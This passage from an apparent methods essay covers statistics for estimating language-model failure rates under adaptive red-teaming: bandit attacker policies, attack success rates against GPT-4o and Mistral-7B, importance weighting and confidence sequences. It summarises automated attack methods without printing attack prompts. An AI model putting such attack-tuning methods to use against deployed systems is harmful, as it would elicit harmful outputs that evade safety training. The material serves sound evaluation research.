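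Changing the target during sampling can also make estimates less precise. Atchadé's *A cautionary tale on the efficiency of some adaptive Monte Carlo schemes* (2009) analyses the equi-energy sampler, in which one chain explores a flatter distribution and a second chain uses the first chain's stored samples as proposals. The second chain's stationary distribution approaches the right one as the store grows, but Atchadé proves that the chain's variance is never lower than that of an ideal chain with an unlimited store, and shows by simulation that it can be much higher.

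Red-teaming systems that reuse a library of earlier prompts could have the same problem. In the extreme case, a tester draws 10,000 prompts with replacement from a library of 500 independent ones. If each prompt always gets the same verdict, the verdicts look independent and the apparent ESS is 10,000. But repeated draws don't reduce the sampling error in the library itself, and the true ESS is about 476.

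### Red-teaming policies that learn

Red-teaming systems that learn usually aim to find failures, not to measure how common they are, so they don't need to meet these conditions. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten attacker models that each write prompts in one style. A bandit algorithm picks the style for each attempt based on the responses so far, balancing trying every style against repeating the ones that have worked. The paper reports the percentage of goals on which the attack succeeded in one attempt (ASR@1) and in ten (ASR@10). Against GPT-4o, one version of the algorithm scored 36.6% and 85.6%, while a second version scored 29.8% and 93.3%.

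The share of failures among all attempts would not estimate θ for any fixed distribution of prompts, because the mix of styles changes. The observed failure rate for each style is also biased. Suppose two styles each make the model fail half the time. The tester tries each once, then gives a third attempt to the style that made the model fail, choosing at random if both or neither did. The recorded failure share for each style then averages 43.75%, because a style that fails to produce a failure at first is less likely to be tried again. The model may therefore look safer than it is against rarely used styles.

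In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the policy learns after every trial and never reuses a combination of instructions that has succeeded. Over 10,000 trials against Mistral-7B, random selection produced harmful responses 25.2% of the time, and two learning policies produced them 36.3% and 56.7% of the time. The learning policies' rates are good evidence that learning helps to find failures, but they depend on how many trials the policy had to learn from. Only the random-selection rate is a failure rate for a fixed distribution. Its 95% interval is about ±0.85 percentage points if the trials are independent.

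*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) also changes the tested model. Its attacker learns to sample from a tilted distribution similar to Wu and Hilton's, but with the judge's average toxicity score in place of the score for an unwanted token. At regular intervals, the method trains the tested model to refuse the prompts found so far and resets the attacker. The old prompts then score poorly, so the attacker has to find different ones. Each round therefore changes the failure rate, the target distribution and the proposal.

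This works well for its purpose of collecting varied prompts for safety training. The Active Attacks attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on an earlier method's prompts, while the earlier method's attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained with Active Attacks. Active Attacks required only 6% more computation.

Averaging over such rounds would not estimate any one model's failure rate. If θ were 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% in four equal rounds, the pooled rate would be 3.75%, nearly four times the final model's rate. A tester should estimate a separate rate for each version. If only the judge has changed, the tester can run the new judge on the stored responses. If the model has changed, the tester needs new responses, but can reuse prompts drawn from the reference distribution D unless the developer has trained the model on them.

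A whole adaptive campaign can still be evidence about a model's safety. Kaur argues that its value depends on how much its results differ between safe and unsafe models. If a campaign elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it elicits harm from 90% of both, finding nothing is not evidence of safety. Measuring those two percentages requires repeated campaigns against models whose safety is already known.

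### Freezing the policy or adapting it less often

The simplest way to get a failure rate from an adaptive sampler is to let it adapt in a pilot run, then freeze its rule and discard the pilot's verdicts. Roberts and Rosenthal prove that a sampler that stops adapting converges to its target if every rule it might end up with would converge to that target when used alone. The tester can then estimate the ESS as for any fixed chain. A pilot that uses 20% of the sampling budget widens the final interval by only about 12%. If the frozen policy generates independent prompts instead of editing earlier ones, τ is 1, but the resulting failure rate applies to the policy's distribution of prompts, not to users' prompts.

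Chimisov, Łatuszyński and Roberts (2018), in *Air Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, object that tuning a sampler by hand takes expertise and time, that the length of the pilot run is arbitrary, and that samples drawn after the pilot can't improve the tuning. They keep using new samples to tune the sampler but change its rule only at scheduled times, and the gap before the k-th change grows like k^β. Between changes, the sampler is an ordinary Markov chain.

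The two-state example shows why the gaps have to grow. Suppose the sampler chooses between 0.1 and 0.9 only at the scheduled times, according to its current verdict. Each choice adds about 1.1 extra failures on average before the effect of the chain's state at that time dies out. With β = 1.5, the sampler makes about 57 choices in 10,000 steps, so the estimate averages about 50.6%, compared with 90% when it chooses at every step. In general, the number of choices in n steps grows like n^(1/(1+β)), so the bias shrinks like n^(−β/(1+β)), which is faster than the standard error only if β is greater than 1.

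Chimisov and colleagues also require β > 1 for their CLT, along with convergence of the adapted settings. For β > 1/2, they prove that the average converges with probability 1. Neither result requires diminishing adaptation when the rules all converge exponentially fast at similar rates. *Almost sure convergence rates of adaptive increasingly rare Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2024) studies the speed of convergence for such samplers.

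Infrequent changes seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. In one of Chimisov and colleagues' experiments, samplers with β = 1, 2 and 3 changed their rules 446, 66 and 24 times in 100,000 steps. By the end, all three estimated the target's 95th percentile about as well as a sampler that adapted at every step. For red-teaming, this approach suits a chain with a known target and a proposal that needs tuning. A pilot is easier to explain and check, and is probably the better default when the tester has the resources for one.

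### Recording the proposal probabilities

A tester who wants to use every verdict can instead record how likely the policy was to choose each prompt. Let qᵢ(x) be the probability, given everything that happened before step i, that the policy chooses prompt x. Give the verdict Jᵢ the weight wᵢ = D(xᵢ)/qᵢ(xᵢ). Then

E[ wᵢJᵢ | past ] = Σ qᵢ(x) · [D(x)/qᵢ(x)] · θ(x) = θ,

so after a number of steps fixed in advance, the average of wᵢJᵢ is an unbiased estimate of θ, however the policy learns. The tested model and the judge must stay the same, and the policy must always give some probability to every prompt that D can produce and that can fail. The errors wᵢJᵢ − θ are also uncorrelated, because each has expectation zero given the ones before it. The tester therefore doesn't need an autocorrelation time, although unequal weights can still make the estimate noisy.

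This rules out many policies. A sampler that edits the previous prompt can usually reach only a few neighbours in one step, so qᵢ is zero for most prompts. One of the two bandit algorithms in Red-Bandit always picks the style with the highest optimistic estimate, so the others have zero probability. The second algorithm, ε-greedy, picks a style at random 10% of the time and otherwise uses the best one so far, so with ten styles, each always has a probability of at least 1%.

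Even then, a policy that is good at finding failures may be poor at estimating their frequency. Suppose D uses ten styles equally, one of which makes the model fail 20% of the time and the others 1%, so θ is 2.9%. Once the policy has identified the most effective style, 10,000 further attempts give these results:

| Attempts with a randomly chosen style | Attempts that use the most effective style | 95% half-width (percentage points) |
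|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.33 |

When the policy chooses a style at random 10% of the time, the interval for θ is much wider than with uniform sampling, because a failure in any of the nine neglected styles has a weight of 10. At 50%, the policy finds more failures than uniform sampling and also estimates θ more precisely.

More complicated policies may not have a simple formula for qᵢ. Zymet and colleagues draw 500 random candidates, give each a noisy score and use the one with the highest score. A tester could estimate the probability of selecting that candidate by redrawing the scores many times for the same 500 candidates, which requires no extra calls to the tested model. Dividing 1/500 by that probability gives the weight for estimating the failure rate under random selection.

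### Confidence sequences for continuous monitoring

If a tester computes an ordinary 95% interval after every verdict and never stops checking, some interval will eventually exclude the true rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 95%, *all* contain the true rate, so the tester can stop at any time and for any reason.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to place imaginary bets against each possible value t of the failure rate. Let Yᵢ be the verdict or, for an adaptive policy, the weighted verdict wᵢJᵢ. Start with a wealth of 1, and after n steps let it be

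Wₙ(t) = [1 + λ₁(Y₁ − t)] × … × [1 + λₙ(Yₙ − t)].

The tester chooses the stake λᵢ before seeing Yᵢ and keeps it small enough that no factor can be negative. If t is the true rate, the expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. At any moment, the confidence sequence consists of the values of t for which the wealth has never reached 20.

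Suppose a tester using fresh prompts from D wants to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% and stakes half of the current wealth on each verdict being a pass. A pass multiplies the wealth by about 1.0005 and a failure halves it. The wealth reaches 20 after about 5,990 passes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 1,390 to the passes needed. Staking everything would reduce the requirement to 2,995 passes, the same as the rule of three, but a single failure would reduce the wealth to zero, and it could then never reach 20.

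An upper limit on θ from weighted verdicts also requires a known maximum weight, because the tester loses the most when a heavily weighted failure appears. The maximum is 10 for the ε-greedy policy with 10% random choice.

These confidence sequences still assume that each Yᵢ has expectation θ given everything before it. Verdicts from an ordinary Markov chain violate this assumption. In the earlier two-state chain, with a failure rate of 1% and failures that last ten steps on average, a failure has a 90% chance of being followed immediately by another. If the tester sets λ to 50 only after failures, the next failure multiplies the wealth by about 50, and the sequence will almost certainly exclude the true rate of 1%. The tester could instead run many independent chains and use each chain's average as one Yᵢ, but each average would have to be free of bias from its chain's starting point.

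An update to the tested model or the judge also breaks the assumption, and the tester then has to start a new sequence. If a provider updated a hosted model without announcing it, the old sequence would continue and mix results from two failure rates.
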